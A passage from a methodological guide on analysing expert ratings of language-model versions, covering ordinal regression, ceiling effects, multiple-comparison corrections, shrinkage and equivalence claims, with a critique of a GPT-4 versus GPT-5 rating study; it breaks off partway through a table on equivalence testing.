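Most of the regressions in the previous section treat a rating as a quantity. Like average ratings, they treat a rise from 2 to 3 as equal to a rise from 4 to 5, even if experts see the second step as smaller. The scale also stops at 5, so a version that already gets mostly 5s has little room to score higher, however much it improves. This *ceiling effect* is likely to become more common as models get better.

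*Ordinal regression* uses the order of the scores without assuming that they are evenly spaced. Its usual form for studies with several raters and tasks is the *cumulative link mixed model*.

### Thresholds and latent quality

The model assumes that a rater forms an impression of a text's quality on a continuous scale, then gives a score that depends on which thresholds the impression has passed. A five-point scale has four thresholds, θ₁ to θ₄, and the model is

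logit P(Y ≤ k) = θ_k − η

Here P(Y ≤ k) is the probability of a score of k or lower, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The text's *latent quality*, η (eta), is not observed directly. It is the sum of the same fixed and random effects as in a linear mixed-effects model, and a higher η makes low scores less likely. The regression also estimates the thresholds, so they can be unevenly spaced.

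Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, 0 and 1.5. A text with η = 0 then has a 50% probability of scoring 3 or lower (logit 0) and an 82% probability of scoring 4 or lower (logit 1.5). Its probability of scoring exactly 4 is the difference, 32%, and its probability of scoring 5 is the remaining 18%.

| Latent quality η | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
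| 0 | 5% | 13% | 32% | 32% | 18% | 3.45 |
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 19% | 35% | 38% | 4.01 |
| 3 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 13% | 82% | 4.76 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 92% | 4.90 |

(The thresholds are invented, and the shares and means are own calculations.)

If a newer version raises η by 1, the odds of passing any given threshold are exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as high. The probability of passing it rises by a smaller factor than this *odds ratio*. For example, starting from η = 0, the share of 5s roughly doubles, from 18% to 38%, and the share of 4s and 5s together rises from 50% to 73%.

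It is easy to mistake a change in odds for a change in probability. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, argue for ordinal regression in research on how people use computers, and describe an odds ratio of 0.30 as making higher ratings 70% less likely. The odds do fall by 70%, but a probability of 50% would fall to 23%, or by just over half (own calculation). Readers are less likely to make this mistake if a study reports the predicted share of each score.

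Readers also need to know which form of the model a study used. A common alternative, the *probit* form, replaces the logit with a function based on the normal distribution and measures differences in standard deviations. Syiem and Velloso fitted both forms to the same ratings and estimated the same difference as −1.20 with the logit and −0.68 with the probit.

### When equal gains look unequal

Suppose the older version's η is 0 on accuracy and 3 on clarity, and the newer version raises both by 1. The mean accuracy rating rises from 3.45 to 4.01 and the mean clarity rating from 4.76 to 4.90. A linear regression would give gains of 0.56 and 0.14 points, and therefore a version-by-criterion interaction of −0.42. A reader might conclude that the developer had worked on accuracy and neglected clarity, although both improved equally on the latent scale. Even if clarity had improved by 2 on that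 scale, its mean rating would have risen by only 0.21 points (own calculations).

The ceiling also affects the standard errors. In this example, scores have a standard deviation of about 1.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity (own calculation), but ordinary linear regression assumes accuracy and clarity scores vary equally. This assumption is why every criterion within one of Georgiou's domains has the same standard error. If scores on some criteria were near the ceiling, the shared standard error is too large for those criteria and too small for the others.

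Georgiou found the largest gains in diagnosis, where GPT-5 led by 2 points on adaptability. A lead that large is possible only if GPT-4 averaged 3 or less, so it partly reflects how much room GPT-4 had to improve. The split result for lesson plans, where GPT-5 trailed by 0.86 points on clarity and practicality, is harder to attribute to a ceiling on the ratings. If the two versions' scores are equally spread, a ceiling can shrink GPT-5's lead but can't turn it into a deficit.

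In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez discuss *removable interactions*, which disappear when researchers stretch or compress the scale without changing the order of the scores. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described them in 1978. In a made-up experiment, 24 people rate their own performance with two typing techniques, on an easy task and a hard one. An analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares mean scores, gives p = 0.002 for the interaction between technique and difficulty, but ordinal regression does not support it.

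Statisticians disagree about which scale should define an interaction. According to Tsandilas and Casiez, Ai and Norton (2003) use the scale of the responses, while Greene (2010) prefers the statistical model's coefficients. Tsandilas and Casiez side with Greene. Both scales can be useful for comparing versions. In the example above, the share of texts scoring 3 or lower falls from 50% to 27% on accuracy, but only from 5% to 2% on clarity. Users would notice the gain in accuracy far more, so the interaction in points reflects a difference that matters to them. It is misleading only as evidence that the language model's accuracy improved more than its clarity.

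### The case against averaging

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article analysing ordinal data treated it as evenly spaced numbers. They show that this can produce false alarms, hide real effects and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem, because a clarity score compressed near the ceiling stays compressed when researchers average it with scores on five other criteria.

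Average ratings can reverse the order of two versions when one is more erratic. With the thresholds above, suppose the newer version has a latent quality of 3.5 and the older one 3, but the newer version's texts vary twice as much. The newer version then averages 4.47 and the older one 4.76 (own calculation), because the newer version's worst texts lose points while its best can't score above 5.

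The averages may be right here. The newer version also gets fewer 5s (73% compared with 82%) and more 1s, 2s and 3s. It counts as better only because the ordinal model estimates large differences among texts that all scored 5, which no rater recorded. A standard ordinal regression, which assumes equal spread across conditions, would also put the older version first. Syiem and Velloso explain how to let the spread differ, but the result then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the latent scale.

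Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps between categories. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality. The original team had used ANOVAs to compare four ways of learning on nine workload ratings and found no differences. Using ordinal regression, Syiem and Velloso found two, in physical demand (p = 0.02) and stress (p = 0.04). But they made three comparisons for each rating, and 27 tests would produce one or two false positives on average if there were no real differences (own calculation). The ANOVAs had also tested whether the four groups differed at all, while the regressions compared particular pairs of groups.

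The same experiment suggests that the scale's ceiling may matter more than uneven steps between ratings. Participants rated the training's usefulness from 1 to 5, and the estimated thresholds were fairly evenly spaced, at 0.71, 0.74 and 0.90 apart. But 53 of the 102 participants gave a 5 (own calculations).

A stronger argument for ordinal regression is that it may need fewer ratings, which would save experts' time. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments based on people's ratings of computer-generated text. With 50 texts per system, ordinal regression detected a real difference about as often as linear regression did with 100. But the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favours ordinal regression. Every simulation also contained a real difference, so the results can't show whether ordinal regression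 produces more false alarms.

### Testing the defence of linear models

The results of a linear regression are in points, which a hospital manager can understand without learning about odds. Guo and colleagues treated their clinicians' scores as approximately continuous, citing common practice in health research. Kiuchi and colleagues also used a linear model to compare AI counsellors. Simulations provide some evidence that the method works, which common practice alone does not. Tsandilas and Casiez generated ratings on 5-, 7- and 11-point scales with even and uneven thresholds. When a factor had no effect, ANOVA gave a false positive about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

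Tests for interactions were less reliable. When both factors had large main effects, neither ANOVA nor any of three rank-based methods reliably avoided finding interactions that didn't exist on the latent scale. A version comparison meets this condition if the newer version is much better and some criteria get much higher scores than others.

In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of regression. Their 216 participants, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, watched television clips and rated the captions' quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7, giving 4,832 ratings of each. The average quality rating for broadcast captions was 5.09 when they were synchronized with the sound and 3.66 with their original delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds. For automatic captions, which had a delay of about two seconds, the average fell only from 5.20 to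 4.81. The drop was larger for broadcast captions in both regressions.

The linear and ordinal regressions gave the same result at the 0.05 level on 12 of 13 tests (own count). The exception was a three-way interaction between caption source, caption delay and the viewer's hearing status, with p = 0.056 in the linear model and 0.018 in the ordinal one. These values fall on either side of 0.05, but the strength of the evidence isn't very different.

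This was a fairly easy test for the linear model because many of the effects were large enough for any reasonable method to find. In each condition, under 21% of the quality ratings were at the top of the scale. For understanding, the share reached 37%, and the conclusions still matched. But a version comparison in which 80% or 90% of the scores are 5s is well outside that range. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which tested how labels such as "human" or "AI" affect readers' judgements of an argument, also reached the same main conclusions with ordinal regression.

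The choice between a linear and an ordinal model therefore seems unlikely to change the conclusion when one version is clearly better and scores are well spread. It matters more for results close to the significance threshold, and most for interactions in which some of the scores cluster near the top of the scale. Researchers can fit both models and treat an interaction with caution if it appears only in the linear one.

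Ordinal regression can't recover differences that the ratings never captured. If all 14 linguists give the newer version a 5, any sufficiently high η fits the data, and the estimate grows without limit. Harder tasks would help, and so would asking the linguists which of two excellent texts is better.

### Proportional odds and raters' habits

The formula uses the same η at all four thresholds, which means that changing to a newer version multiplies the odds of scoring above each threshold by the same factor. This is the *proportional-odds assumption*. Suppose 20% of the older version's texts score 1 or 2 and 20% score 5, while 5% of the newer version's texts score 1 or 2 and 20% score 5. The odds of scoring above 2 rise from 4 to 19, but the odds of scoring 5 stay the same. A single odds ratio would not show that the newer version makes fewer serious mistakes but doesn't write more excellent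 texts.

Syiem and Velloso recommend testing the assumption and, if it fails, letting the effect differ between thresholds. This test will often miss a violation when there are few raters, so researchers should also report the share of ratings at each score. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* addresses the more basic question of when researchers should reduce two sets of ratings to summary numbers at all. A single mean could not have served both the accountant and the copywriter in the earlier example.

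Raters also differ in how they use the scale. A random intercept for each rater in effect shifts all of that rater's thresholds together. This works for someone who is simply harsh, but not for someone who avoids 1s and 5s, whose outer thresholds are further apart than other people's. The strict psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues, who gave nearly every answer a 2 on stating the AI's limits, would need a very wide gap between the first two thresholds. Researchers can estimate separate thresholds for each rater, but only from many ratings. Georgiou's linguists each gave at most 12 per domain, too few to place four thresholds reliably.

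### What rank tests leave out

Some researchers avoid the spacing problem by replacing scores with ranks. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) distinguishes these rank tests from ordinal models. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, for two separate groups, ranks all the scores together, which preserves their order. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for paired scores, subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, so it treats a rise from 1 to 3 as larger than a rise from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso point out that this assumes something about the distances between ratings.

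The same problem can arise in an ordinal regression. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by therapists and language models, and fitted a cumulative link mixed model to differences between ratings, from −4 to 4. The model treats the differences as ordered categories, but subtracting the ratings already assumes that all one-point steps are equal.

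Neither Wilcoxon test accounts for raters and tasks at the same time. Suppose ten lawyers score both versions' answers to 20 questions. A signed-rank test on the 200 pairs treats them as independent, even though each lawyer supplied 20 of them and each question appears in ten. Averaging each lawyer's differences first would account for the lawyers but not the questions, and it would again assume that the steps between ratings are equal.

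The *aligned rank transform* extends ranking to studies with several factors by subtracting estimated effects before ranking the scores. Tsandilas and Casiez conclude that researchers should stop using it. In their simulations of yes-or-no responses with no real effects, the method gave false positives about 20% of the time, or roughly 70% to 80% when only 6% of the responses were "yes". A linear mixed-effects model stayed close to 5% in both cases. Ranking doesn't remove ceiling effects either. In the typing example, all four rank-based methods found the interaction (p < 0.01 for each) that ordinal regression did not support.

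## Reading results across many criteria

After fitting a regression, researchers usually want to know which criteria the newer version improved on. To find out, they run *post-hoc tests*, which compare particular conditions. Georgiou's paper reports 29, one for each criterion. Every extra test is another chance of a false positive, so researchers often correct the p-values for a *family of tests*, the set of comparisons over which they want to limit that chance.

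### Two error rates

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. If the versions don't differ at all, and k independent tests each use the threshold α, the rate is

1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.05, this is 26% for six tests and 77% for 29.

Scores on criteria in the same rubric tend to move together, partly because of the halo effect, and this lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If the version differences correlate at 0.5 within each of Georgiou's domains and are unrelated between domains, that chance falls from the 77% for independent criteria to about 68%. If they correlated perfectly within each domain, the study would in effect contain five tests, and the chance would be 23%. The expected number of false positives is 29 × 0.05 = 1.45 in all three cases, but correlation groups them, so more studies have none and a few have them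 throughout a domain (own calculations). Five significant criteria in one domain may therefore all have the same chance cause, such as a panel that happened to like one text.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. A developer screening 29 criteria for possible weaknesses might accept one false lead in 20. A hospital that would switch versions because of any significant result should worry more about the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive. If the versions don't differ on any criterion, every significant result is a false positive, so the two rates are equal.

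### Four corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a panel rates two versions on five criteria, and the tests give the p-values in the second column. (They are invented, and the corrected values are own calculations.)

| Criterion | Uncorrected | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Tukey, all pairs of ten means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
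| Completeness | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| Clarity | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.37 |
| Relevance | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.60 |
| Tone | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.99 |
| Significant at 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

**Bonferroni** multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. Dividing the threshold by that number has the same effect. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.002 (0.05/25) for up to 25 comparisons in *iRULER*, a study of a writing-feedback tool. The closely related Šidák correction solves the formula above for α, which gives a threshold of 0.0102 for five tests, compared with 0.0100 under Bonferroni. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends Šidák for confidence intervals in samples of under 100, after simulations that included ratings from 1 to 5.

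With five tests, **Holm** sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 4, then by 3, 2 and 1. A corrected value cannot be lower than the one before it, so several tests can end up with the same value. In *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing models, three comparisons had a corrected value of 0.065 for this reason. Holm controls the familywise error rate as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer significant results, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for p-values.

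**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula for the i-th smallest of M p-values:

q(i) = the smallest value of p(j) × M / j, over all j ≥ i

Clarity has the third smallest p-value, 0.020. Its corrected value is the smallest of 0.020 × 5/3 = 0.033, 0.045 × 5/4 = 0.056 and 0.300 × 5/5 = 0.300, which is 0.033.

**Tukey's method** accounts for the gap that chance alone produces between the highest and lowest means of k equally good conditions, which grows with k. It compares the difference between each pair of means with the distribution of that gap. In a large sample, comparing three versions on one criterion raises the t-value needed for significance from 1.96 to 2.34. With two versions there is only one pair, so no adjustment is needed.

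The last column of the table shows the results of treating each combination of version and criterion as a separate condition. Two versions and five criteria give ten means and 45 pairwise comparisons, and none of the five differences between versions remains significant.

A correction can matter just as much with real data. Gelman, Hill and Yajima analysed an eight-site programme for premature babies in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009). The programme's effect was significant at seven sites without a correction, at six with Benjamini–Hochberg and at five with Bonferroni. Correcting for more comparisons also requires more test items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons requires about 2.1 times as many items to detect the same difference.

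### The family behind Georgiou's p-values

Georgiou used Tukey's method, and the published p-values are consistent with a correction across all pairs of means. A domain with six criteria has 12 means, six per version, which form 66 pairs. Only six of these pairs are of interest, because they compare the two versions on the same criterion. Another 30 compare two criteria within one version, and the remaining 30 compare different criteria across versions, such as GPT-4's creativity with GPT-5's clarity. Assessment has five criteria, so only five of its 45 pairs are of interest.

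The effect of this family shows in the version coefficient for validity, which has a t-value of 1.14 in both the assessment regression and the post-hoc table. Its p-value is 0.26 in the regression but 0.98 in the post-hoc table.

The next table takes the weakest significant result in each domain and corrects it for only the five or six version comparisons, using Bonferroni. (The last two columns are own calculations. They assume complete data and a random intercept for each rater.)

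| Domain and criterion | t | Reported p | Uncorrected p | Corrected for 5 or 6 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan: pedagogical soundness | 3.65 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Assessment: depth and breadth | 3.42 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |
| Diagnosis: relevance | 3.44 | 0.05 | 0.0011 | 0.007 |
| Research: depth of analysis | 3.60 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Ethics: fairness | 3.84 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

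The reported p-values are seven to ten times too large for the question Georgiou was asking, but the conclusions don't change, because the same 24 criteria are significant with no correction, with Tukey's correction over all pairs, and with Bonferroni correction over all 29 criteria. The missing version slope for raters is a greater threat to the weaker results. Adding it would at worst lower the t-value for relevance in diagnosis from 3.44 to about 2.5, which is not significant after correction for six tests.

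The choice of which family of tests to correct for would matter in a study with smaller differences. With the standard error in Georgiou's lesson-plan domain, a version needs a lead of 0.39 points for significance without a correction, 0.52 with Bonferroni for six tests and 0.65 with Tukey for 66 pairs (own calculations). A true improvement of half a point could easily fail to reach significance because the software also compared creativity scores with clarity scores.

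Georgiou doesn't name the software for the post-hoc tests, but R users often run them with the emmeans package. When two factors interact, its guide recommends comparing the levels of one factor separately at each level of the other, which here means comparing the versions within each criterion. The package then applies a separate Tukey correction to each criterion, and since each criterion has only two means, nothing is corrected. A careless user can therefore get either one family of 66 comparisons or six families of one comparison each. Researchers who want to correct for all six tests have to request it, for instance with the "cross.adjust" setting documented in *Summaries, predictions, intervals, and tests for emmGrid*. The package's output also gives the size of the family, as in "emmeans: tukey method for comparing a family of 3 estimates", and if a paper copied this line into its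 table, readers wouldn't have to work out the size themselves.

Researchers who rank many models must also choose which family of tests to correct for. The example in *evalci* has nine models, which make 36 pairs. It highlights only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36, because the program tested every pair and a ranking implies all of those comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports results for two families, neighbouring ranks and all pairs, both fixed before anyone saw a p-value. Either approach is defensible, but a researcher who chooses the family after seeing the results can pick the one that makes a favourite result significant.

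### Where Georgiou's text and table disagree

For lesson plans, Georgiou writes that the post-hoc test showed significant differences "across all criteria except clarity and practicality". But the table reports a significant difference on that criterion too, with GPT-4 ahead by 0.86 points (t = 4.38, p < 0.01). Only creativity, content quality, and structure have larger t-values.

A different correction can't explain the disagreement. The uncorrected p-value is about 0.00002, and even with a Bonferroni correction for all 309 pairs of means in the five domains, it would be about 0.007 (own calculations). A misprint in the table is also unlikely, because 0.86 divided by the standard error gives the reported t-value. Georgiou also describes GPT-4's plan as "more accessible" and GPT-5's as "richer" but "more demanding", which agrees with the table.

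Georgiou was probably counting the criteria on which GPT-5 was significantly better, and clarity was the exception because GPT-5 was significantly worse. Someone who reads only the text would still wrongly conclude that the two plans were about equally easy to use, and the abstract and conclusion also omit GPT-4's lead. When a study reports that a criterion was an exception, readers should check the sign and size of the estimate.

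### Why "significant here, not there" doesn't show a difference

In assessment, GPT-5's lead was significant for depth and breadth of evaluation (0.64 points) but not for level appropriateness (0.14 points). It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5 improved more on depth than on level. To test that, we need the difference between the two leads and its standard error:

difference = 0.64 − 0.14 = 0.50

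standard error = √(0.19² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.27

The t-value is about 1.9 and the uncorrected p-value about 0.06 (own calculations), so the evidence that the two criteria differ is much weaker than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

Gelman (2005), in *the difference*, explains the mistake with two experiments. The estimated effects are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is far from significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Stern developed the argument in a 2006 paper and called the error ubiquitous.

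The problem also arises when p-values are much further from the threshold than 0.048 and 0.052. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman points out that p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If two identical experiments produced these results, the gap between the estimates would be about 1.1 times its standard error (own calculation), yet most readers would call the first experiment a failure and the second a clear success.

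The standard error of 0.27 for Georgiou's two criteria is probably a little too large. A linguist who generally prefers GPT-5's text prefers it on both criteria, so this preference cancels when we subtract one lead from the other. A regression with a separate version slope for each rater would account for this. If a linguist's version differences correlate at 0.5 between criteria, the t-value would be about 2.3 instead of 1.9 (own calculation). But someone who chose these two criteria after seeing the results would have to correct for the ten possible pairs of criteria, and neither t-value would then be significant.

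### Testing the interaction

The *F* test of the interaction between version and criterion tests whether the version effect differs between criteria, without having to pick two criteria to compare. The *F*-value compares how much the version effects vary between criteria with how much they would vary by chance. A value near 1 means they vary no more than chance would produce. According to the guide to emmeans, testing all the interaction contrasts together gives the same result as this *F* test.

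Georgiou's regressions contain the interaction, but the paper doesn't report the test. It can be worked out approximately from the published table (own calculations):

| Domain | Range of GPT-5's leads | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plan | −0.86 to 1.57 | 17.9 | <0.001 |
| Assessment | −0.21 to 0.64 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| Diagnosis | 1.17 to 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Research | 0.79 to 1.57 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
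| Ethics | −0.07 to 0.93 | 3.9 | 0.002 |

GPT-5's lead clearly differs across criteria in lesson plans, and also in ethics, mainly because GPT-5 gained nothing on transparency. In diagnosis, the six leads vary no more than expected by chance. The ratings therefore give no real evidence that adaptability improved more than accuracy or safety, although Georgiou's conclusion singles it out because GPT-5 had its largest lead there.

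The assessment result shows why both kinds of test are useful. Some evidence suggests that the version effect differs between criteria, but it comes mostly from depth and validity. GPT-5 led by 0.64 points on depth and trailed by 0.21 on validity. These two effects differ by 0.86 points (t = 3.2, p ≈ 0.02 after a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs; own calculations).

Sometimes a mixture of significant and non-significant results does reflect a real difference between criteria. In *Benchmarking large language models on a Chinese radiation oncology technology examination-preparation question*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 1,053 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy was significantly higher in practical ability (62.6% compared with 38.8%) but not in professional knowledge (62.3% compared with 59.6%). The gains differ by 21 percentage points, about 3.6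 times the standard error if we treat all the answers as independent (own calculation). The conclusion that GPT-5.4 improved more in practical ability is sound because of this calculation, not because one gain was significant and the other was not.

### Whether to correct at all

Statisticians and researchers have argued for decades about whether to correct for multiple comparisons. According to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), the clearest objection came from Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of *Epidemiology*. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Rothman argued that corrections reduce false positives but miss more real differences. He also rejected the assumption behind routine correction, that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data.

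Thomas Perneger made a more practical objection in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*. With Bonferroni, the interpretation of a result depends on how many other tests the researchers ran. If a new version leads on accuracy with p = 0.02, the result is significant when the panel scored only accuracy but not when it also scored tone and clarity, even though the texts and their accuracy scores are the same. Perneger thought it generally best for researchers to describe which tests they ran and why.

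Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, offers a rule for when to correct. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test of one hypothesis at 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive if that hypothesis of no difference is true.
2. Running other tests beside it doesn't change that chance.
3. The chance of at least one false positive does rise with the number of tests.
4. That higher chance matters only for a joint claim that one significant result would be enough to support, such as "the versions differ on accuracy, clarity or tone".
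5. Researchers should therefore correct for joint claims, and leave the tests uncorrected when they make a separate claim about each criterion.

By this standard most corrections are inconsistent. Rubin cites García-Pérez's review of 109 psychology articles that used corrections, all of which interpreted each test separately. He also describes three studies in which the researchers used Bonferroni for two tests and called one result non-significant because its p-value was between 0.025 and 0.05. In one case the first author told Rubin that a peer reviewer had requested the correction.

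Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, defends corrections. He replies to Rothman that chance can distort the size of an effect, and sometimes its direction, even when no effect is exactly zero. He also argues that corrected tests can show which criteria differ, not only support a joint claim, because Bonferroni limits the familywise error rate even when some of the differences are real and others are not. Frane is right about this, so the researchers in the 109 articles were entitled to interpret their corrected results one at a time, even if Rubin is right that they didn't need to correct them.

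The disagreement is about which error rate a reader should care about, and for version comparisons that depends on how the researchers chose their headline result. Suppose two versions are equally good, and a team tests six unrelated criteria at 0.05. If the team had always intended to report on safety, it will wrongly report a difference in safety 5% of the time. If it would have reported whichever criterion came out significant, it will report a false difference 26% of the time. Rubin's statement that each test keeps its 5% error rate is true in both cases, but in the second case the error rate for someone who reads only the headline is 26%.

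Critics also object that nobody knows where a family of tests ends, and they ask why it should stop at one paper and not include every test in a researcher's career. Frane answers this objection less completely, replying that families are "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", as are sample sizes and thresholds, and recommending a middle course. For version comparisons, the criteria for one domain are a natural family, because a lesson planner will read those results together. If someone claims that a version improved "in at least one domain", the family should include all 29 criteria. Researchers still have some choice, so they should state the family they used and publish the uncorrected p-values so that readers can apply a different correction.

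### Shrinking the estimates

Gelman and colleagues prefer a different solution. They doubt that two real conditions ever have exactly the same effect, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly overestimating its size. A correction such as Bonferroni leaves each estimate where it is and widens its confidence interval. They instead put all the effects in one *hierarchical model*, which treats them as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the average. This is called *shrinkage*:

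shrunk effect = average + w × (estimated effect − average)

w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

Here σ² is the variance of the true effects and SE is the standard error of one estimate. If the true effects vary little compared with the noise, w is close to 0 and the estimates move most of the way to the average. If they vary a lot, w is close to 1 and the estimates hardly move.

A rough version of this calculation estimates σ² from the spread of Georgiou's results within each domain (own calculations):

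| Criterion | GPT-5's reported lead | w | Lead after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment: depth and breadth | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Assessment: validity | −0.21 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| Diagnosis: adaptability | 2.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Lesson plan: clarity and practicality | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.77 |

For diagnosis, the exceptional lead on adaptability shrinks to the average lead, because its difference from the other leads could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's lead on clarity barely changes. This summary seems more informative than a list of which tests passed a threshold, but it is approximate, and a w of 0 overstates what the data show. A full Bayesian analysis would average over the plausible values of σ², which span a wide range with only six criteria.

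Gelman and colleagues tested the hierarchical model with simulations based on coaching programmes at eight schools, whose true effects differed only slightly, and compared every pair of schools. In an uncorrected analysis, at least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant comparisons had the right direction. With the hierarchical model, these figures were 5% and 89%. When they compared the average mathematics scores of US states, where the true differences are large, the hierarchical model supported more confident conclusions than a correction for the false discovery rate did. The model corrects more strongly when the data are noisier, which a fixed multiplier such as Bonferroni's can't do.

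The simulations drew the true effects from the distribution that the model assumes, so they show the method at its best. The assumption is also harder to defend for criteria than for schools. It requires that, before seeing the data, nobody has reason to expect a larger effect on one criterion than on another. Gelman and colleagues call this a natural assumption for several measures of the same thing and warn that mixed outcomes need more work. Someone who expects GPT-5 to write longer plans might expect it to gain on depth and lose on ease of use. Moving both effects towards a common average would then hide a difference they had good reason to expect. The statistical model can include such knowledge, for example by giving content criteria and usability criteria separate averages.

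### Naming the important criterion first

Researchers can avoid much of this dispute by choosing one *primary criterion* before they collect any ratings. MPOG (2025), a research group that studies anaesthesia and surgery, suggests using a primary outcome or a single overall measure instead of correcting p-values. Researchers can *preregister* their choice, which means putting the plan in a dated public record, to show that they made it in advance.

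Georgiou names no primary criterion. If the study plan had made accuracy the primary criterion for diagnosis, its p-value of about 0.001 could have been reported without correction, and the other five criteria would have been secondary. An overall measure, such as the average of all six criteria, also needs only one test. But an average can hide a loss on one criterion, as it does for lesson plans, so researchers still need to publish the estimate for each criterion.

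Tests planned in advance still need correction for multiple comparisons. Many textbooks exempt them, but Frane finds no scientific basis for this. Two independent tests have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive, whether or not they were planned. Planning does fix the number of tests, which makes a meaningful correction possible. If researchers choose their tests after looking at the data, nobody knows how many others they would have been willing to run.

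Zhu and colleagues show how to plan for many tests. They compared four model configurations and fixed three families of tests in advance: six overall comparisons, 24 within exam subjects and 90 within smaller sections. They applied the Holm correction separately in each family, so the 90 minor comparisons didn't make the significance threshold stricter for the overall comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. However, each family has its own 5% risk of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across all three can approach 14% if the families are independent (own calculation).

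The correction also depends on the decision the results will inform. Frane describes a treatment that regulators would approve if it beat a placebo on any one of five outcomes. Without a correction, a useless treatment would pass about 23% of the time. If regulators required a significant result on all five outcomes, testing several outcomes would not inflate the false positive rate, so no correction would be needed. Likewise, a hospital that adopts a new version only if it is significantly better on both accuracy and safety could test each at 0.05. Such a rule makes real improvements harder to establish. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain on each of six criteria has only a 26% chance of detecting all six if the tests are independent (own calculation).

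### Counting significant criteria

Papers often summarise their results as a count, such as "the new version was significantly better on five of six criteria". The count is a poor measure of improvement because it depends heavily on the size of the panel. Suppose a new version is truly 0.4 points better on each of six criteria, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. On average, about three criteria will be significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. With four times as many raters, the standard error falls to about 0.1 and nearly all six will be significant, although the true improvement is still 0.4 points (own calculations).

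Georgiou's domains had panels of different sizes, which makes their counts hard to compare. In research, GPT-5's lead of 0.79 points on depth of analysis was significant with 14 linguists. In diagnosis, with only six clinicians, the same lead would have had a t-value of 2.3, which is not significant after Georgiou's correction. Both domains have a count of six out of six, although GPT-5's average lead was larger in diagnosis.

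A count also depends on how finely the rubric is divided, because one difference can count several times when criteria overlap, as five of the six in ethics do. It also treats a 0.64-point lead the same as a 2-point lead, and a criterion on which the new version is significantly worse the same as one on which nothing changed. For lesson plans, "five out of six" therefore leaves out GPT-4's lead on clarity. A chart of all the version effects with their confidence intervals takes little more space than the count and would have shown that lead clearly.

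## Null results, effect sizes and how large a study must be

Georgiou concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-5 "performed equally well" in assessment because a test found no significant difference between them. With only two raters per domain, instead of 14 linguists or six clinicians, the study would probably have found almost no significant differences, and by the same reasoning Georgiou would have concluded that the versions were equally good at nearly everything. A non-significant result can mean that two versions are about equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference, and the p-value alone can't show which.

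### Not different, equivalent, or no worse

Researchers who find no significant difference often go on to claim that the versions are equivalent, or that the new one is no worse. Both claims need a *margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What the new version's score minus the old one's must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The study detected no difference | The 95% confidence interval includes zero |
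| The versions are equivalent | The 90% interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero |
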